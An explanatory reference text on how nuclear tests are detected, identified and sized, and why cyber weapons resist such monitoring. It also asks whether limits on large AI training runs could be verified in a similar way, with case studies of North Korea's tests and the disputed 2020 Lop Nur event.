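# Observable Testing of Nuclear Weapons, Cyber Weapons and AI

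## When a weapons test can be seen from outside

An observable test is a weapons test that outsiders can detect, recognise and act on without the tester's cooperation. A nuclear explosion is the standard example. When North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, more than twenty seismic stations recorded it, one as far away as South America. The stations belong to a monitoring network, then only 60 per cent operational, run by the CTBTO, the body in Vienna that is preparing to verify compliance with a treaty against nuclear tests. According to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, the states that had signed the treaty received a first automatic analysis of the explosion's time, place and magnitude in less than two hours. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep up through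 rock. The CTBTO takes this as confirmation that the explosion was nuclear.

Cyber weapons, by contrast, can be tested in a locked room without anyone outside noticing, whether the attack works or fails. *Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2011) defines them as software that can achieve military objectives by disabling computer systems, networks or their key functions. A state can try one out on a cyber range, which is a closed network, often of virtual machines, that imitates the network the attacker means to enter. The ranges described in *Cyber Ranges*, a short guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduce an organisation's own systems and the internet around them, with simulated traffic, web pages and email.

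Artificial intelligence lies somewhere between nuclear and cyber weapons in how easily outsiders can observe it. Companies build the strongest AI models in large data centres, which outsiders have some chance of finding, but it is much harder to see what a finished model can do. The difference matters for verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as any process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that the other is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. If outsiders can watch for a stage of AI development, as they watch for nuclear explosions, states could agree to limit that stage and check on each other from a distance.

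### Banning an event instead of counting weapons

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Checking a limit of that kind requires counting rules and people to do the counting. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile, and inspectors could then pick a missile at short notice and check. The host could cover the warheads to protect its secrets, as long as inspectors could still count them. A bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20, because both sides normally kept the bombs in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, which expired in February 2026.

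Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". A single explosion breaks this rule, so a violation can be detected without knowing how many warheads the party owns or where it keeps them, and without sending inspectors into an arsenal. The treaty does provide for on-site inspection, but only of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres that monitoring instruments have already helped to identify. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists the treaty as not in force.

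A test ban restrains the development of new weapon designs but leaves much else unrestricted. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) stresses that the treaty bans nuclear-explosion testing but does not forbid a state to maintain or even expand its nuclear forces. Computer modelling remains legal, as do experiments with fissile material that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. China stopped testing in 1996 and continued to enlarge its arsenal.

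States can sometimes count weapons from outside too, when the weapons are large and stay in one place, so the contrast between the two kinds of agreement is not quite as sharp as it sounds. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with the SALT agreements of the 1970s. Diplomats call the tools for this, such as satellites and seismometers, national technical means. A state uses them without the other side's permission.

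Nobody can count cyber weapons that way. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can permanently destroy and that their owner could keep regenerating. Inspection would also be difficult, since a programmer can write malicious software almost anywhere. A state would have to open all its government networks to a rival, which would expose them to the attacks that the agreement was supposed to limit. Lamberth and Scharre see a related difficulty with AI. A weapon with advanced software can look just like one with simple software from the outside, and a state that passes an inspection can update the software after the inspectors leave. For both technologies, restricting an event therefore looks more attractive than limiting a stockpile, but this requires an event that outsiders can notice.

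### Four conditions for an observable test

A ban on a test is verifiable from outside if the test meets four conditions:

1. *Necessity.* A state cannot get the capability without the test. France, for example, based its newest nuclear warhead on a concept that it had validated in its last test series, in 1995, because it could no longer prove a new one by testing.
2. *External signature.* Some physical or digital effect gets out of the facility or the country, to where others can measure it, as the xenon did that reached Yellowknife.
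3. *Distinguishability.* Observers can tell the signal from the signals of innocent activity. Seismologists have to tell an explosion from an earthquake.
4. *Timeliness.* The signal comes early enough for other states to respond. A country's first nuclear test normally comes before it has a usable arsenal.

The list is this reference's own tool for comparing the three technologies. Its ingredients are older, and each comes in degrees.

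How necessary a test is depends on how much assurance a government wants in its weapons. The National Research Council judges that under a test ban "weapons deployable with confidence" will stay within the range of designs that a state has already tested. The qualifier "with confidence" matters because a government that is content with a weapon it only half trusts can skip the test.

Whether outsiders can detect a weapons test depends on their instruments as well as on the test itself. Every monitoring system has a detection threshold, the smallest event or facility it can reliably find, and investment can lower it. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* emphasizes this point. In the 1940s nobody knew how to monitor the whole earth for nuclear tests, and supporters of arms control gradually built the means, adding seismic sensors and, later, satellites. This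 history is a reason not to declare any technology permanently unobservable, but it doesn't show that every technology will become observable in the same way. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not anyone has a seismometer good enough to record it, whereas a closed network may emit no signal for a better sensor to detect.

The concept of distinguishability comes mostly from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who use the word for how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what AI governance can learn from arms control, summarizes their contrast between missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Vaynman and Volpe pair distinguishability with integration,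 meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, the other side needs inspections, but if the technology is also in use everywhere, those inspections reveal too much. They consider arms control close to hopeless for technologies with both problems, among which they include cyber weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe's history of rockets also shows that the difficulty of telling military from civilian technology can change. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans dropped their demand, and the SALT agreements followed.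 Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the rockets having become different, and only slightly to better satellites.

Even the definition of a cyber weapon makes tests hard to detect from outside. A paper at the National Security Archive adopts the scholar Thomas Rid's definition of a cyber weapon as code that someone uses, or designs, with the aim of threatening or causing harm, and sensors cannot detect that aim. Activity at a cyber range is not a reliable sign of a weapons test either, because companies and schools use the ranges to train staff and test products.

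According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a Congressional Research Service report, the US government has in the past called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This standard is less strict than requiring immediate detection of every violation. Nuclear monitors always learn of a test after it has happened, but that is usually soon enough because nuclear innovations took a long time to develop. Borghard and Lonergan argue that this lag gave states time to respond, and that cyber techniques don't because they can appear with little or no warning.

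### The argument about cyber weapons and AI

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to Lamberth and Scharre, training the leading models took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks at a time, while using a finished model generally takes far less computing. A capability evaluation tests what a finished or partly trained model can do, for instance whether it can break into a computer system.

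The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Roughly:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip achieves × running time in seconds

A developer can reach the same FLOP total with half the chips by running them for twice as long, so the total is a poor guide to how large a building an observer should look for. To judge size, analysts count H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the size below which satellites may start to miss a facility.

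The argument under examination runs as follows:

1. Nuclear tests meet the four conditions well enough for states to verify a ban on them.
2. Tests of cyber weapons do not.
3. Large AI training runs meet some of the conditions now.
4. So limits on AI may be verifiable, for a time, where limits on cyber weapons are not.

The words "well enough" in premise 1 are vague. In early 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, the United States wanted seven, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Daley points out that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. Better instruments can reduce the doubt, but somebody still has to decide how much is acceptable, and the same will be true of AI.

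Rowe and colleagues disagree with Premise 2. They think cyber weapons are so unreliable that states will have to test them on real targets, where others will see the tests before any serious attack.

Premise 3 needs the most scrutiny because it treats an AI training run as the equivalent of a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion both shows the designers that the device works and produces the signal that outsiders detect. In AI, the training run uses large amounts of power and many chips, but a separate capability evaluation, which needs much less of either, shows what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related argument. It says nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, while there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they occur.

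That is a good objection to any agreement that limits what models can do. It has less force against an agreement that limits training runs, because monitors wouldn't need to know what a model can do, just as seismologists can detect a nuclear test without knowing what the warhead is for. But a limit on large runs also restricts runs that would have produced harmless models, and it misses dangerous abilities that arise in other ways. Daley, who favours monitoring training as a near-term measure, concedes that it would govern "a feasible warning indicator, not capability itself".

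Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They expect military AI to look just like civilian AI from outside, and to spread so widely that no state will tolerate inspections. But the test-ban treaty avoids a similar problem by forbidding any nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones, so nobody has to work out what an explosion was for. A limit on all training runs above a certain size, civilian and military alike, would make their purpose irrelevant in the same way. Observers would still have to tell a training run from other work the same chips can do, and a run above the limit from one just below it. Daley suggests that this might take information on chip inventories, network traffic and the workload itself. Very little of that is available without the operator's help. Verifying an AI limit would therefore depend on outside observation to find the data centres and on cooperation to learn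 what goes on in them.

Observers also have less time than in the nuclear case, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley thinks a system that discovers a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Observers would have to notice the data centre, or the run while it is still under way.

The conclusion holds only "for a time" because a dangerous capability may come to require less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that smaller facilities are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and that there are more ordinary buildings to check. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an AI agreement do.

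## How nuclear tests are detected and identified

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. Some of that energy travels far beyond the test site, as seismic waves through rock and as low-frequency sound through the air and the sea. An explosion above ground gives off a flash of light that satellites can detect. Radioactive particles and gases may drift downwind for weeks.

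The CTBTO's network, the International Monitoring System, records all of these except the light. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90 per cent of them are already running, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. Individual states own the satellites and use them as part of their national technical means.

Seismologists detect an event by establishing that something shook the ground at a certain time and place, then identify it by working out whether it was an earthquake, a mine blast or a bomb. The network also picks up volcanic eruptions, meteors and accidents such as the 2020 Beirut explosion, so detecting an event does not show that it was a nuclear test.

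### The signals and the sensors

Most tests since 1963 have taken place underground, where seismic waves are the main signal. The explosion pushes the rock outwards. This produces a compression wave called a P wave, which travels fastest and reaches distant seismometers first. S waves, which shake the rock from side to side, arrive next, followed by surface waves, which travel along the earth's crust rather than through its interior. Analysts compare arrival times at several stations to calculate where and when the event began. The network's 50 primary seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and analysts can request records from 120 auxiliary stations to refine the estimate. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), seismic monitoring can detect explosions with a yield, or energy release, of about one kiloton or less anywhere in the world. A kiloton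 is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

Explosions in the atmosphere produce infrasound, which is too low for people to hear. The plan provides for sixty stations that detect it with microbarometers, which register tiny changes in air pressure. Each station has several microbarometers set well apart, and the order in which the wave reaches them shows which direction it came from. The CTBTO certified the newest station, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, on 5 October 2026. Every station has to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, and fuel is hard to deliver to Palmer, so engineers built this one to run on solar panels and batteries, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*.

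Infrasound also gives a rough yield, because larger explosions make deeper sounds. American analysts worked out a formula from nuclear explosions that they had recorded 1,300 to 8,500 kilometres away:

log E = A log P + B

Here E is the energy and P is the dominant period, the time from one pressure peak to the next. *Multi-parameter constraints on empirical infrasound period-yield relations for bolides* (2025) compiles later versions, some of them for meteors. In one, A is 3.75, so doubling the period corresponds to about thirteen times the energy.

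Sound from an underwater explosion can get trapped in a deep layer of the ocean and cross a whole basin with little loss. Eleven stations monitor the oceans for it. Six use hydrophones, or underwater microphones. The other five use seismometers on land to pick up the sound as it strikes the coast, and *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* calls these T-phase stations. All eleven provided full coverage for the first time in 2026, after a repair announced in the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

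The hydrophones can detect small underwater explosions from thousands of kilometres away. *A Search for Hydroacoustic Signals from Bolides* (2026) lists explosions of known size that they recorded, including a charge of about 100 kilograms that went off east of Argentina on 1 December 2017. The sound reached a station at Ascension Island, nearly 6,000 kilometres away, 67 minutes later. A one-kiloton bomb is about ten thousand times as powerful as that charge. Measuring the size of an explosion is harder than detecting it, because its depth and its echoes from the seabed change the pressure that reaches a distant hydrophone.

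Radioactivity travels more slowly, at the speed of the wind. Eighty stations will draw air through filters and measure the radiation from the particles they catch, and forty of these will also look for radioactive xenon. An underground explosion traps most of its particles in melted rock, but xenon can still seep out because it is a noble gas and reacts with almost nothing.

Satellites can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere by its double flash of light. The first flash fades almost at once because the shock wave heats the air around the fireball until the air turns opaque and hides it. As the shock front cools, the air clears and a second, longer flash shines through. The United States launched its first Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions in October 1963, and its GPS satellites now carry detectors too. Space has no air to produce a double flash, so satellites detect explosions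 there by their pulse of X-rays.

Even a double flash may not settle whether a nuclear explosion occurred. In September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded one over the far southern ocean. A White House panel of scientists thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but many other experts think it was. Nobody found radioactive debris that both sides accepted as proof.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

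Many earthquakes are too deep to be nuclear tests. Tests take place in the top kilometre or two, and the deepest hole ever drilled goes down about 12 kilometres, whereas earthquakes can start hundreds of kilometres down. Seismologists work out the depth from the delay between the P wave that travels directly to the seismometer and the part of the wave that first goes up and bounces off the surface. For a shallow event this delay is too short to measure well, so depth can't show that an event was a bomb.

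The direction in which the ground first moves also helps distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first P wave should push the ground up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. A clear downward first movement at even one station is therefore good evidence against an explosion. However, the first movement from a small event is often too faint to distinguish from background noise.

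Seismologists also compare two magnitudes. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one more unit means waves ten times as large. Body-wave magnitude, written mb, measures the P waves, while surface-wave magnitude, written Ms, measures the slow waves along the crust. An earthquake puts more energy into the slow waves than an explosion of similar size, because it breaks a much longer stretch of rock and takes longer to do it. At the same mb, an earthquake's Ms is typically about one unit higher than an explosion's. This comparison works well for large events, but small ones may produce surface waves too weak to measure, and a few explosions don't fit the pattern, such as North Korea's 2006 test, which had unusually strong surface waves for its mb. For small events recorded at close range, the ratio of P waves to S waves has become one of the best ways to tell explosions from earthquakes,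 since explosions produce relatively weak S waves.

Identification can go wrong. In August 1997, American officials suspected that a small seismic event near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, was a nuclear test. Closer analysis located the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site, and showed that its waves looked like those of an earthquake.

Industrial blasting worried seismologists more. In the early 1990s they estimated that a handful of countries with large mining industries used about five million tonnes of chemical explosives a year. If every blast shook the ground as efficiently as a nuclear test does, hundreds a year would exceed magnitude 4.5, and monitors would face too many false alarms. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) compares the size of several hundred explosions with the signals they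 produced and shows why this does not happen. Mining companies usually fire their charges one after another, with short delays, and the signal is commonly 1.5 to 2 magnitude units weaker than that of a single well-buried blast with the same total energy. By the paper's figures, 1,000 tonnes of explosive in a mine would register at around magnitude 3, compared with a possible 4.6 for a single well-buried blast. Seismic bulletins list about a hundredth as many detectable blasts as the early estimates predicted. A few sites do produce strong signals from charges of several hundred tonnes, and Khalturin and colleagues suggest that monitors may need to give those sites special attention.

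### Proving that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but a single large chemical blast makes much the same waves as a nuclear one. After North Korea's sixth test, the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) stated that the explosion could "only be classified as nuclear once corresponding airborne radioactivity is detected". Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces radioactive xenon, which chemical explosives don't produce, so detecting the gas can settle a doubtful case.

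Analysts must work out where detected xenon came from, because nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. South Korean monitors reportedly found xenon-133 after the 2017 test, but Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) cautioned that analysts still had to rule out other sources. The CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Nuclear Test* describes using weather data to trace the air back from the station to its source. Analysts can also compare xenon isotopes, which decay at different rates.

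Decay also limits how long after a test xenon-133 can be detected, because half of any amount disappears in about five days. In 2013, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia detected xenon around 55 days after North Korea's third test, when less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 was left.

Monitoring stations often detect no radioactive gas after a nuclear test. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* reports xenon after only two of North Korea's six tests, those of 2006 and 2013. By one estimate, North Korea contained more than 99.9 per cent of the radioactive material from its 2009 test. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* therefore leaves open the possibility that the country simulated the test with conventional explosives. The CTBTO's stations found no radioactivity after the 2017 explosion either.

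Hardly anyone doubts that North Korea's 2017 explosion was nuclear, mainly because it was so big. The seismologist Thorne Lay points out in Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here's how we'd know* that a chemical blast above magnitude 6 is very difficult to set up. This argument is weaker for the 2009 test, because a chemical explosion could reach its magnitude of about 4.5, although North Korea would have had to pack a thousand tonnes or more of explosive into a tunnel and set it all off at once. Formally, the CTBTO only supplies the data, and each member state judges for itself whether an explosion was nuclear.

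### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground test from its body-wave magnitude. For hard rock like that at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site, Khalturin and colleagues give the formula

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Take North Korea's 2017 test, with a magnitude of 6.1. Subtracting 4.45 leaves 1.65, and dividing by 0.75 gives 2.2. The yield is then 10 to the power of 2.2, or about 160 kilotons.

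The estimated yield is very sensitive to the magnitude. The CTBTO first estimated the magnitude of the same explosion at 5.8, which corresponds to only 63 kilotons. Raising the magnitude by 0.3 multiplied the estimated yield by two and a half.

The rock matters even more. For the American test site in Nevada, the corresponding formula is

mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Nevada lies in a geologically active region, where the hot rock below absorbs more of the P wave, so an explosion of a given size measures about half a magnitude unit lower than it would at Semipalatinsk. A magnitude of 6.1 in Nevada would mean about 490 kilotons.

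Seismologists can disagree for years about which formula to use. After India's nuclear tests of May 1998, American seismologists applied the Semipalatinsk formula and concluded that the explosions were smaller than India had announced. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, argues that this formula does not suit the Indian site. He finds that the seismic record fits an explosion of about 60 kilotons in granite, close to what Indian scientists calculated from radioactive samples. Sikka had a stake in the answer because he belonged to India's nuclear programme, and the dispute was partly about whether its hydrogen bomb had worked. But he is right that a formula from one test site can give the wrong yield at another. Seismologists are still refining these formulas. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, derives a new one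 from explosions that the Soviet Union set off for civilian purposes.

The table applies the Semipalatinsk formula to four of North Korea's tests. The magnitudes for 2006 and 2009 come from Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009), and the rest of the data comes from the CTBTO. The yields are rough because no outsider has been able to calibrate the formula for the North Korean site.

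| Test | CTBTO stations that recorded it | Magnitude | Yield from the formula | Xenon at CTBTO stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 22 | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons | after two weeks |
| May 2009 | 61 | 4.52 | 1.2 kilotons | none |
| February 2013 | 96 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons | after about 55 days |
| September 2017 | 134 | 6.1 | 160 kilotons | none |

The network also detected the two tests of 2016, and its location estimates improved over time. According to the Arms Control Association, the area in which the explosion must have taken place was nearly 700 square kilometres smaller in 2013 than in 2006. In 2017 it was 109 square kilometres, well within the 1,000 that the treaty allows for an inspection.

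In 2017 the network gave member states its data immediately and a first automatic analysis about an hour later. Analysts issued a hand-checked bulletin two days after the explosion. They also recognised that a second event, eight and a half minutes after the explosion and two magnitude units smaller, was not another test. Later evidence suggested it was the collapse of the cavity the bomb had left.

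This record is impressive, but North Korea did little to hide its tests. It announced the first one six days in advance, and it used the same site every time, so monitors knew where to look. The tests show that the network can detect and locate explosions of a kiloton or less under those conditions, but they are weaker evidence that it could do so if a state tested unannounced at an unfamiliar site. Lay's rule of thumb is that monitors can identify underground explosions anywhere in the world down to about magnitude 4, or roughly one kiloton. They can identify much smaller ones at old test sites, where they have hundreds of earlier explosions for comparison.

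### How the treaties followed the monitoring

When negotiators began to discuss a test ban in 1958, seismologists had very little data. The first formula linking magnitude to yield was based on a series of chemical explosions and a single underground nuclear test, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*. The negotiators needed the formula to estimate how many earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a bomb of a given size. Each earthquake that seismologists could not identify might require an inspection, so the number of unidentified earthquakes directly affected how many inspections a treaty would need.

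The two sides also distrusted each other's data. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tonnes of chemical explosive underground and told the negotiators that the seismic signal matched that of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe this without supporting details, few of which emerged until the 1990s. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet report understandable, given the difference between the two countries' rock. Their formulas suggest that 660 tonnes at Semipalatinsk would produce a seismic signal like that of about three kilotons in Nevada.

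Distrust also contributed to the deadlock of early 1963 over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and the Americans feared that without inspectors the Soviets would test in secret. The governments also disagreed about how an inspection should work. They eventually signed a treaty that banned only the tests they could monitor from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing did not slow much. States had carried out 499 tests before the treaty was signed and carried out another 436 in the ten years after, most of them underground.

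Verifying the next treaty required measuring the size of explosions as well as detecting them. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the formula for Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons there would have a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. American analysts knew that the rock at the two sites differed but argued for years about how much to correct for it, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations.

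The two countries settled the question only by cooperating. In the joint verification experiments of 1988, each let the other's scientists measure the yield of a test on its own territory, first in Nevada and then at Semipalatinsk. The American team ran a cable underground near the device and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave the yield without any seismic formula. Seismologists could then check their magnitudes against a yield that both sides accepted. The treaty finally came into force in December 1990 and also obliged each side to share data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of selected explosions.

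Scientists began preparing for a complete test ban long before politicians were ready for one. The Group of Scientific Experts, a body of seismologists from many countries, began work at the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1976 and ran three large trials. In 1984 its members exchanged basic measurements of seismic events, and in 1991 they exchanged the recorded waveforms. The last trial began in 1995 and ran a prototype of the present network, with a data centre in Virginia that processed seismic records around the clock. Daley takes the group's two decades of work as evidence that joint technical trials can come before a political agreement. He adds that the group had an existing arms control system to work within.

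The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty cannot come into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified it. Russia remains a signatory but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

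Deciding how much doubt to accept was a political choice in 1963, and Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that this is true of verification in general. As Daley summarises her view, evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because detection limits and false alarm rates can be measured and cheating has drawbacks, but what counts as "adequate" verification within that range is a political judgement. Her history includes the dispute over decoupling, which means muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that the geology and engineering would favour a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science.

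The treaties mostly support her view. In the 150-kiloton treaty, the two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Seismic measurements could not have determined how many breaches to tolerate. The US Senate rejected the comprehensive ban in 1999. The Federation of American Scientists' *Monitoring Nuclear Testing is Getting Easier* reports, from a 2017 review by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that monitoring has improved dramatically since then, but the United States has still not ratified the ban. Technical work can still matter a great deal when two governments already want an agreement, as the experiments of 1988 showed.

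In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds no clear violation of any test-ban treaty and no known major failure of the CTBTO's network. A test that everyone missed would not appear in the record, but Lay says researchers generally accept that they have not missed any nuclear explosions.

The threat to the ban now comes mainly from governments. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. President Trump also accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny. The American accusation that China carried out a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in 2020 remains unresolved. An on-site inspection might help settle it, but the Arms Control Association notes that inspections are not available until the treaty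 comes into force.

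## Nuclear tests too small to identify, and weapons built without tests

North Korea's tests were easy cases for the monitors. The United States accuses China of setting off and muffling a small nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western region of Xinjiang. This case is much harder, and more than six years later no independent expert has been able to establish whether the explosion took place. A more basic problem with the nuclear model is that some states have built bombs without testing them.

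### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said in Geneva that China had hidden its activities using decoupling, which muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. He gave a date for only one test and did not give its yield. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

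Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations under the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed "concerns" about Lop Nur but did not allege a violation. China denied the new charge, and its foreign ministry said Washington was making up excuses to resume its own tests (Zhou 2026, *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*). That suspicion was plausible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno brought up the announcement just before he accused China. But such a motive would not make the accusation false.

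The United States published some evidence on 17 February. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion". The same day, the CTBTO (2026) said that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Both events were far below that level, so the data alone could not show their cause with confidence.

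Eleven days earlier, the CTBTO had said it detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. The two statements are compatible because the instruments recorded the tremors, but the signals were too weak for analysts to identify.

Two jolts close together can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of a cavity, or from earthquakes, according to an article in *Science* excerpted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* (2026). The locations don't favour a collapse. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that both are more than 100 kilometres from the old test site. But locations are unreliable for events this weak, and the true distances could be much smaller. The order of the signals is also a problem. The seismologist Steven Gibbons pointed out, in comments reproduced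 on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, that another signal arrived from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one labelled as the explosion. If the label is right, the earlier signal can't have been a collapse caused by that explosion.

The best evidence for an explosion is the shape of the seismic waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found strong P waves and relatively weak S waves in its own recording of the event, as an explosion would produce. It added that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Data from more stations would have helped, and China has several, but Piotrowski (2026), in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, notes that it was allegedly withholding their data in 2020. Even proof of an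 explosion would not show that it was nuclear, since a large mine blast can be just as strong.

Satellite images did not settle the matter either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They found no significant change, including at Tunnel 5, where other analysts have reported a lot of activity since 2020. A test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in Tunnel 5 without leaving marks visible to a satellite. Later images show digging at Lop Nur, with three tunnels and rigs for drilling deep shafts. One image analyst thinks two of the shafts are "most likely" for nuclear explosions. That would support the American claim about preparations, but it is not evidence of whether a test took place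 in June 2020.

### Why the accusation depends on decoupling

The formula for Semipalatinsk, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, relates magnitude (mb) to yield in kilotons (Y). For a magnitude of 2.75, log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, which gives a yield of about 5 tonnes.

China's last announced test, on 29 July 1996, offers a rough check on whether this formula suits Lop Nur. UC San Diego's *China earthquakes and nuclear tests* gives that explosion a magnitude of 4.9 and a yield of about 1 to 5 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives 4 kilotons, while the Nevada formula gives 16, well outside that range. However, seismologists derived both formulas from much larger explosions than the one alleged in 2020. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that magnitude 2.75 might correspond to tens of tonnes, and the Nevada formula gives 36 tonnes for that magnitude.

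Even a nuclear explosion of 5 tonnes would break the treaty. But it would be a hundredth the size of the smallest explosion the CTBTO's network can reliably identify, and far smaller than the tests of hundreds of tonnes that DiNanno said China was preparing. If the event in June 2020 was a test of hundreds of tonnes, something must have muffled it.

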